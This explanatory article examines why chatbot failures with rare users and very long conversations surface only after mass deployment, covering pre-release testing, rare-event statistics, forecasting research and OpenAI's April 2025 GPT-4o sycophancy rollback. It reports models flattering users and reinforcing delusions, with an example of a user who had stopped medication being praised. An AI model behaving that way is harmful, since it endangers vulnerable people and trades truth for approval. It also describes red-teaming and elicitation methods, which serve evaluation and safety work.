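# Rare user types and tail interactions that only mass deployment of chatbots reveals

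## Chatbots, their tests before release and their rare users

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language, usually in writing. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a language model, a large neural network that produces text. People mostly use chatbots for mundane tasks. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and found that nearly 80% were about practical guidance, information or writing.

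Some chatbot failures harm only a few kinds of people, such as people thinking about suicide. Others appear only in unusual use, such as conversations of hundreds of messages. Developers test their models before release, but the tests seldom include these people or conversations, so the failures tend to be discovered afterwards, among hundreds of millions of users.

### From text predictor to chatbot

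Developers build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, they train a neural network on an enormous collection of writing until it predicts the next piece of text well. The resulting base model can continue any text, but it may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of an answer. Post-training then turns the base model into one that a person can talk to.

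OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing a failed update to GPT-4o, gives a plain account of post-training. Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect ideal responses, some from human writers and some from existing models, and train the base model to imitate them. They then use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system rates them and adjusts the network to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

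The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for particular qualities. OpenAI's include correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Because several scores apply at once, their relative weights shape the result as much as the scores do.

Suppose, for example, that someone describes a plan to put their savings into a café. Reply A calls the plan brilliant, while reply B points out that the rent exceeds the likely takings. A signal for accuracy gives A 0.5 and B 0.8, and a signal for user approval gives A 0.9 and B 0.4. If the developers weight accuracy at 0.8 and approval at 0.2, B scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.58. With equal weights, A scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60, and training then pushes the model towards praise, although the developers never intended to build a flatterer.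 Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or of the user's own interests.

Developers also repeat post-training after a chatbot's release. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each combining many smaller adjustments that staff had tested separately. A product with one name is therefore a series of somewhat different models, and any of them can have a new fault.

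### What testers look for before release

OpenAI's account also describes how the company checked new versions after training, as of May 2025. Other companies' procedures differ in detail, but these types of check are common.

An offline evaluation is a fixed set of test prompts or conversations that developers run on a model before release. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Developers can easily repeat these tests and compare two versions of a model on the same prompts, but the tests cover only situations that someone thought to include.

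Expert spot checks depend less on a list. Staff who know the Model Spec well talk with each new model and judge whether its behaviour feels right, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". An experienced tester can notice an oddity that doesn't show up in any score. But a handful of model designers testing at work don't represent the public well, and few of them are likely to confide in the chatbot for nine hours a day.

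Safety evaluations could stop a launch. OpenAI wrote that they focused mostly on "direct harms performed by a malicious user". For its most capable models, it also checked whether a release might cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it commissioned red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They look for both known and new harms.

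Most of that work assumes a hostile user who wants something dangerous from an obliging model. The rare users considered here mean no harm to anyone else, and the obliging answer hurts them. OpenAI did test how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but its release process had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy. A supportive-sounding answer to a person with a dangerous idea can pass a test that checks only for forbidden content.

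The last check is the A/B test, in which a small share of real users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups' average behaviour. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. Only this check involves members of the public in their ordinary lives, including those in serious trouble. But averages hide those people, because the average goes up if a new version pleases 999 users slightly more and badly harms the thousandth. The harmed user may not complain, since a person whose false belief the chatbot has just confirmed has some reason to press thumbs up.

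Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues argue in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that prevailing evaluations measure how well a system performs tasks and neglect how it affects its users. Some mental health tests do measure those effects, but OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) observes that most have concentrated on emergencies. Emergencies are the easiest cases to recognise, because someone who mentions suicide outright gives a model much clearer evidence than someone who has slept two hours a night for a week and feels that everything is finally making sense.

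The checks have changed since the spring of 2025. That October, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which included baseline tests for mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, and had said at the launch that it was still working on better benchmarks in this area.

### Who is talking, and how

A rare user type is a kind of person who makes up a small share of users and to whom a chatbot's behaviour can be far more harmful than to most. A tail interaction is a pattern of use that is far from typical, such as a conversation of hundreds of messages or many hours of use a day.

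Rare users and tail interactions can occur separately. A fourteen-year-old who asks one question about how long a person can safely go without food is a rare user in an ordinary exchange. A sociable adult with no psychiatric history who spends three weeks working out a theory of physics with a chatbot is an ordinary user in a tail interaction. When the two coincide, as when a person already losing touch with reality talks to a chatbot all night, it is hard to tell afterwards how much the person and the length of the conversation each contributed to what happened.

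A tester can often add a rare user, such as someone who is suicidal, to an offline evaluation by writing one well-chosen message and reading the reply. Testing a tail interaction such as a long conversation takes more work. The three-hundredth reply depends on the exchanges before it, including the model's own earlier answers, so a person or a program playing the user has to produce the whole conversation. A test set of single prompts cannot include such a conversation.

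Three groups of users recur in the evidence. People in crisis have suicidal thoughts, an urge to harm themselves or other acute distress. Minors are under 18. People prone to delusion are liable to form firm false beliefs that persist despite plain evidence to the contrary. They include people with a psychotic illness or in a manic episode, and possibly people who have never been diagnosed. One person can belong to all three groups, and can move in or out of a crisis within a day.

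Of the groups in this section, minors are the least clearly rare. Teenagers are numerous, but OpenAI's published usage data exclude everyone under 18 and so don't show what share of users they make up. Minors belong here because tests designed around a typical adult leave them out, along with people in a manic episode.

### A billion users a week, and a different mix

What counts as rare also depends on the number of users. OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), dated March 31, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, which is the best figure for April 2025, when the failed GPT-4o update went out. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put it at more than 800 million, up from 100 million in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). CTV News reported that the number passed 900 million in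 late February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), from the end of August, gives a figure of more than one billion weekly users, which the company repeated in September.

One in every thousand ChatGPT users amounted to half a million people in April 2025 and more than a million by September 2026. A condition that affects half of one percent of users affects five million people in every billion, more than the population of many countries. These totals are somewhat uncertain. OpenAI's latest figure is 1.2 billion, but Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI has acknowledged duplicate counts in its own research, since one person may have several accounts or devices. The rare groups would still be large unless the correction for duplicates were enormous.

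The mix of users has also changed since 2023. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that roughly 80% of weekly users had typically male names in early 2023. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the feminine share of names that the researchers could classify rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. By May 2025, adoption in the poorest countries was growing more than four times as fast as in the richest.

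A year later the pattern had gone further. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that use had grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia since July 2023, and that people who mainly write in a language other than English now make up more than half of active users. The age mix is changing more slowly. According to the Harvard Gazette, adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all messages in mid-2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) shows that the share from people over 35 rose in nearly every country over the following year.

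The way people use ChatGPT has also changed. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%. Only 11% of use fell into the category OpenAI labels "Expressing", which covers personal reflection, exploration and play. But the Harvard Gazette gives a total of 2.6 billion messages a day in July 2025, so 11% would be about 290 million a day. After the failed update, OpenAI said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

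People also use the product more the longer they have it. In a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. This average can rise even if nobody talks to the chatbot through the night, but the increase means that a trial lasting a few weeks may miss habits that take six months to form.

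The adoption data describe the groups that matter here only indirectly. Gender is inferred from first names, age is self-reported, and nothing is recorded about who is in crisis or losing touch with reality. *How People Use ChatGPT* (September 2026), a paper on India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, adds that outsiders cannot re-analyse the company's summary statistics, and that least is known about use in the places where it is growing fastest. It shares its main title with the study by Chatterji and colleagues. The data do show that the user population keeps changing. A developer who tuned a set of tests to the users of 2023 would have designed them for a much smaller and more male population.

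### Did it take a billion users?

A failure can be rare across all users for different reasons. The model may fail once in an enormous number of conversations, whoever the user is. Only a large volume of conversations will reveal a fault like that, and it is hard to blame a company for learning of it from its users. Or the model may fail most of the time with a rare kind of user. A tester who played that kind of user would find the failure within an afternoon. The two cases look the same before release, because in both the test scores are good and nobody has complained.

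A recent study suggests that testers can find at least some chatbot failures without mass deployment. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the study in August 2026. In it, 157 simulated users, each with symptoms of a mental health crisis, held conversations with a large range of models. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, compared with roughly 2% to 36% for the newest models. Testers can find a failure this frequent with few users, as long as they think to simulate the right kind.

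Imagining the right one may be the hard part, though. Transluce published more than two years after GPT-4o's launch, after the older models had become associated with cases of suicide and psychosis. It also made its simulated users more realistic with anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about their mental health. The test exposed no real person in crisis to a model, but some of the knowledge behind it came from mass deployment. It is much less clear that anyone could have written those 157 characters in the spring of 2024 than that the models would have failed on them.

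## The arithmetic of rare failures

Whether a test catches a failure depends on how often the failure happens and how many conversations the testers run. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen conversation goes wrong in some particular way. A conversation avoids the failure with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

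1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a failure happens in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. Testers who run 1,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day with the same model, about 1,000 of them will fail this way, or one every minute and a half. The testers would have needed about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure before release.

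If each of n queries has a small chance p of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure is roughly np when np is small, so doubling the number of queries roughly doubles that chance. The approximation becomes inaccurate as np approaches 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The paper correctly gives the average as one harmful answer a day, but it also puts the chance of at least one at about 1. The full formula gives 63%, so more than a third of days would pass without a harmful answer.

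In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used automated graders to count how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 broke the company's content rules in a sample of real traffic. Per 100,000 replies, they counted 3.7 violations concerning self-harm, 5.2 concerning mental health and 32.1 concerning emotional reliance on the chatbot.

### What a clean test rules out

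Testers more often face the reverse problem. They have run n conversations, seen no failure, and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. A common approach is to look for the value of p that would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p. The rule works well for n above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their keyhole operations.

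After a test of 1,000 conversations with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 300,000 failures. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 0.3%.

A model could also stay within the bound while failing everyone in a small group of users. OpenAI has reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of its weekly users, which would be 700,000 people out of a billion. A random sample of 1,000 users would include nobody from that group about half the time. If the model failed everyone in the group, the failure rate across all users would be 0.07%, still below the 0.3% that the clean test allows.

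All this assumes that graders notice every failure in the test. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. New kinds of failure are even harder to notice, because one odd reply among hundreds of thousands seldom looks like a pattern. Williams and colleagues allowed for this in deployment simulation, a method that takes real conversations with an older model and replaces the last reply with one written by the new model. They assumed that their audit would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. To be confident of seeing ten cases of each of up to ten new kinds, they needed to expect about twenty of each. With roughly 700,000 sampled replies, that put the detection threshold near 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000.

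OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest measurable rate of a behaviour at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The company acknowledges that a million samples would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The formula gives just under a 10% chance of catching it.

### When vulnerable people also talk longest

A single failure rate averages over users the model serves well and users it fails often. Developers can learn more by splitting the rate into three numbers: the share of users who are vulnerable, the share of those users' conversations that run long, and the failure rate in those long conversations. If all users have the same number of conversations, multiplying the three gives the share of all conversations that are long, involve a vulnerable user, and fail.

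Suppose 0.1% of users are vulnerable, 10% of their conversations run long, and the model fails in 10% of those. Then it fails in 1 in 100,000 conversations (0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 1,000 times a day if there are 100 million daily conversations.

The developer probably doesn't know what share of vulnerable users' conversations run long. The share for all users, which might be 1%, is easier to get from usage logs. If the developer uses that figure instead, the product falls to one in a million, and the developer expects 100 failures a day when there will be 1,000. The estimate is ten times too low because vulnerable users in this example are ten times as likely as the average user to have long conversations. Using the overall figure is safe only if vulnerability and conversation length are unrelated. That seems unlikely, since a person in a manic episode may hardly sleep and a lonely person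 has fewer other people to talk to.

A group's share of users can also understate its share of conversations. If vulnerable people also start three times as many conversations as everyone else, they account for about 0.3% of conversations instead of 0.1%. Daily failures then rise to about 3,000, thirty times what the developer expected.

This is also why Transluce could find frequent failures with only 157 simulated users. If the model fails in 10% of long conversations with vulnerable people, 30 such conversations will include at least one failure 96% of the time. A random sample of all conversations would have to be about 10,000 times larger to do the same. But a targeted test only measures how the model treats a certain kind of person. To learn how many such people there are and how long they talk, a developer needs data on real use.

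### What an A/B test averages away

The averages in an A/B test can hide harm to a small group, and we can calculate how much. *Zero to Hero* (2021), a paper on the statistics of online experiments, explains that the overall effect of a change equals its average effect on the people it touches multiplied by their share of all users. Suppose an update makes every member of a group that is 0.07% of users switch from approval to disapproval and changes nobody else's opinion. The approval rate then falls by 0.07 percentage points, for example from 50% to 49.93%.

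How many users would a company need to detect that? Call the two groups in the experiment arms, with n users in each. The difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings, 0.5 when half the users approve. Experimenters conventionally accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. To meet both conditions, the true difference δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives the rule of thumb that appears in Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), *Power Analysis is Essential*:

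n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here that is 16 × 0.25 / 0.0007², or about 8 million users in each arm. A company with a billion users could manage it. But the example optimistically assumes that every harmed person turns against the product and registers this in a rating. If only one in ten does, δ shrinks to 0.00007. The required number of users is inversely proportional to the square of δ, so it grows a hundredfold, to about 800 million per arm. The two arms together would need more people than use ChatGPT in a week.

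An update that turned 0.07% of users against a chatbot would move the average about as much as a design change that Kohavi and colleagues tested on the website of SeaWorld Orlando, a theme park. They replaced square buttons with rounded ones and compared about 1.4 million users in each group. The share of users who clicked a button went from 47.13% to 47.21%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

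If an update harms a few users but pleases enough others to raise the average, a larger experiment only makes the company more confident that the update is an improvement. OpenAI had favourable A/B results for the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

Experimenters can correct for this dilution by analysing only the users whom the change could have affected, which *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) calls triggered analysis. If a company could identify the 0.07%, ten of them in each arm would be enough to detect the effect, which would take about 14,000 users per arm. The method works when software records who reached the changed part of a website. But a new chatbot model reaches everyone in its arm, and no log records who is prone to delusion. The company would have to guess from people's messages, and when a condition is this rare, most of the people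 it flags may not have it.

Companies can also compare more than averages. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes how LinkedIn also measured whether an experiment made outcomes more unequal, using an index that economists developed for incomes. This could reveal an update that helps most people a little and hurts a few badly, if the company measures something finer than a thumbs up or down. With only two possible ratings, the average already determines what share of people gave each, so an inequality index adds no information.

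### Forecasting from near misses

The calculations so far record only whether each test conversation failed, so they treat all 1,000 conversations in a clean test the same. But some of those conversations may have come much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Anthropic, uses these near misses to forecast what will happen at a larger scale.

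A language model generates its words partly at random, so the same query can produce different replies. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a sampled reply to it shows a given behaviour. One query might have an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and another 1 in 100. Both would probably look harmless to a tester who tried each once, but the developer has much more reason to worry about the second.

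Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest a developer should expect among n queries. A test of 1,000 queries gives estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but the developer wants to know Q(1,000,000).

It would be a mistake to extend the probabilities themselves. If Q goes from 0.001 to 0.01 when n grows tenfold, another two tenfold steps at that pace bring it to 1, and the next brings it to 10, which is impossible for a probability. Jones and colleagues instead convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

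ψ = −log(−log p)

As p rises from 0 to 1, −log p falls from infinity to 0, and the outer logarithm maps that range onto the whole number line. More dangerous queries still have higher scores, but now every score converts back into a probability no greater than 1.

The rest comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

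log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. By definition, one query in n scores above the threshold ψ(n), so S is 1/n there and its logarithm is −log n. That gives −log n = aψ(n) + b, and solving for the threshold,

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Because a is negative, the threshold rises linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues print log n − b in this last formula, which doesn't follow from the previous step and looks like a misprint. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a follow-up to the method, has a plus sign instead. To make a forecast, a developer fits the line to the ten highest test scores and extends it.

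Suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above 0.001 and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 0.01. In natural logarithms, −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 2/3. If the score follows a straight line, every further tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by 2/3 again.

| One query in | −log p | Elicitation probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
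| 10,000 | 3.07 | about 5% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | about 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | about 26% |

The developer has tested 1,000 queries and found hardly any that fail even 1% of the time, but should still expect the worst query in a million to fail about a quarter of the time. The misprinted sign would raise the forecast for one query in 10,000 from 5% to 99%.

### How good the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 queries, small enough to measure directly. In most experiments, the queries were automatically generated attempts to obtain dangerous information that a model should withhold. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast fell within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of these misuse cases.

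A factor of ten is a wide margin, since it can separate 2% from 20%. The researchers' baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the many queries nowhere near failure influence its estimate of the extremes. It underestimated the risk of the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here because they may lead a developer to release a model.

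The method also worked without hostile users. The team generated instructions that set a model up as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, then gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for instance, to seek more power. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The researchers note that multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model does in open conversation.

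The misuse experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because a single pass through the model is enough to calculate it. A real harmful answer can take many forms, and estimating the chance of any of them requires sampling many replies to each query. Smaller-scale experiments did this, and the forecasts remained accurate, but the sampling took a lot of computation.

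Several groups have since made the sampling more efficient. Angell and colleagues first showed how much testing a single reply can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them in its most likely reply, but with 74% at least once when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request.

To save samples, the researchers alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the copy once in 10. If each harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. Five hundred samples from the copy then contain about 50 harmful replies, which add up to 0.05 of a failure, and 0.05 divided by 500 is the correct 1 in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original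 would probably have contained no harmful replies. In the experiments, this technique needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to get matching results. It also worked for sycophancy, which the researchers tested with leading questions from users who ask for nothing harmful.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, monitor replies as the model writes them and sample more from the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in failure. Their method doesn't need an altered copy of the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using more precise estimates of this kind in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

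Even with better estimates for one query, it is still necessary to test many, because wording matters so much. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times, with no attempt at trickery. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

### The same people in the test and in the world

These methods, from the rule of three to the straight-line forecast, can predict later failures only if the test and the later use draw on the same mix of people, requests and conversations. Jones and colleagues state this assumption. They drew their test queries and their simulated deployments from the same generated pool, and left changes in the mix to later work. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case for unseen queries with some success, but they had split their rephrased requests at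 random, so nearly every "unseen" query had close variants in the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the straight-line forecast on harder data. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In another experiment, models had to guard a password, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while the 891 prompts representing deployment usually contained at least one. When the test set contained none, the line fitted only the ordinary prompts and badly underestimated the worst case.

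They responded by training the model itself so that its worst failures fall closer to the line, which cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold in the password experiment. But the training used examples of the rare attacks, so a developer can't do the same for a kind of user nobody has thought of.

An evaluator could instead choose the mix of prompts explicitly, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does, and estimate the probability of failure under that mix. This at least makes the assumption visible, but the estimate still applies only to the prompts the evaluator chose.

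Deployment simulation comes closer to real use because it starts from real conversations. Williams and colleagues still had to leave out people who don't let OpenAI use their data, along with Temporary Chats, which some people may use to discuss things they don't want on record. They also simulated only one reply at a time, in conversations that an older model had helped to shape. They predicted 10.6 emotional reliance violations per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was three times as high. They trace most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live product, so this error isn't evidence that users had changed. But simulating single replies can't show whether a new model leads people to talk for longer.

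A test population can also match the real one almost perfectly and still be useless for measuring failures among the people it leaves out. Suppose a developer recruits testers who match ChatGPT's users in every respect, except that none of them is prone to delusion. If people prone to delusion make up 0.07% of users, adding more testers of the same kind will narrow the bound on the failure rate only for the other 99.93%. The test scores would be the same whether the failure rate in the missing group was 0% or 100%.

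## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The release was in effect an unplanned experiment on roughly 500 million weekly users, though a seriously flawed one. No users stayed on the old version for comparison, the experiment lasted about four days, and OpenAI's accounts include no count of people harmed. But the company and its staff have described in unusual detail how every check failed to stop the update.

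### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for April 25 list better problem-solving in science and mathematics, a change in when the model saves memories of earlier conversations, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, but The Decoder reported that he also admitted it "glazes too much", slang for flattering people too much.

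Users soon began posting examples. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, highlighted one in which the chatbot called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more worrying ones. In one of them, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Some of the people posting such exchanges were mocking the model or trying to provoke it, so although the posts are good evidence of how it behaved, they don't reliably show who was at risk.

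OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. Developers can edit these instructions without retraining the model, but doing so has less effect than new post-training. Willison believes the edit removed the line "Try to match the user's vibe", though OpenAI had not confirmed this. On Monday, April 28, the company began fully reverting to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

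### Changes that looked good one at a time

The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested individually. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

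To see how this can happen, suppose training favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 0.30 points (all numbers here are invented). The thumbs signal shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.20, and another change shifts it by 0.15. Either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead, by 0.10 or 0.15, but together they put the flattering reply ahead by 0.05. Staff who tested the changes separately would have seen a slightly warmer model each time.

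Earlier research had shown that user ratings were likely to encourage sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed existing data on which answers people prefer and found that an answer was more likely to win if it matched the user's views. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Later work also points to post-training as a cause, though only for some kinds of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. The base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, while every post-trained version did. But the base models already deferred to claims in users' prompts.

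It isn't clear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described them as part of how the company normally shapes a model's behaviour. Three days later, OpenAI wrote that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on them, which Willison and the former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe took to mean that the company had never trained on them before. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

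OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It could test the explanation directly by retraining the update without the thumbs signal and checking whether the flattery disappeared. If it did this, it didn't publish the result, and Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had given only high-level summaries of its fixes. The explanation fits the earlier research well, but outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

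### How the update passed each check

The fullest account of the decision is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to the article, engineers built many candidate versions of the update, then A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations.

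OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations "generally looked good", especially those testing behaviour. But none of the tests used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy, although the company's own Model Spec included a rule against it. The safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, a model's tendency to reflect the user's manner and mood, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

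One candidate, which staff called HH, did better than the rest in the A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it every day. The Times doesn't give the size of either effect.

HH flattered people in general, so the A/B test's averages did not hide the change as they might hide a rare harm. Instead, the flattery appeared in the results as an improvement. Someone who compares two replies side by side may well choose the one that praises them, and tire of praise only after a week of it. OpenAI blamed itself for concentrating on short-term feedback and neglecting how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Daily return covers a longer period than a single rating, but people may return because the chatbot is useful or because they can't leave it alone. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure by saying that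 people return to a product they find useful.

Most users may never have turned against HH. The Times reports that the company's "most vocal users" hated it, but people who complain online are not a random sample. The A/B test may have correctly measured what the average user liked.

Accounts conflict about the last check, the hands-on testing. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but that they hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about its tone and style. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had judged HH to be off. The Times also reported that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

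The two accounts differ on whether managers overruled a vague unease among OpenAI's specialist testers or a correct diagnosis of the problem. They agree that favourable data from users outweighed the testers' judgment. OpenAI has since called the decision wrong. It doesn't say how often testers had felt similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to tell how much weight their unease deserved at the time.

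### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said it would formally approve each model's behaviour before launch and treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B results looked good, a rule that would have applied to the testers' objection to HH. It also promised sycophancy tests, better offline evaluations and A/B experiments, and release notes that explain known limitations. It would sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch, although people who volunteer to test software probably differ from people in a crisis.

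*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary from May 2025, objects more broadly that OpenAI was adding a test for the fault it had just discovered but still had none for faults that nobody had named. The commentary recommends testing for everything in the Model Spec and letting the expert testers collectively veto a launch unless someone can persuade them to approve it. It also notes that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. The company's first statement had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, which would improve the signal without removing the incentive to please.

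Commercial pressure to bring people back remained. In October 2025, according to the Times, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

### The version that came back

OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier GPT-4o with "more balanced responses". Staff called this version, released on March 27, GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and that Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

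GG had also done well with the public. Willison noted on the day of its release that it had reached second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the answers they prefer. The release notes described it as more intuitive and collaborative. But one user had already noticed a change in late March, complaining, according to CTV News, that ChatGPT had gone from neutral and cold to a personality that "talks like a youth pastor trying to act cool with the kids".

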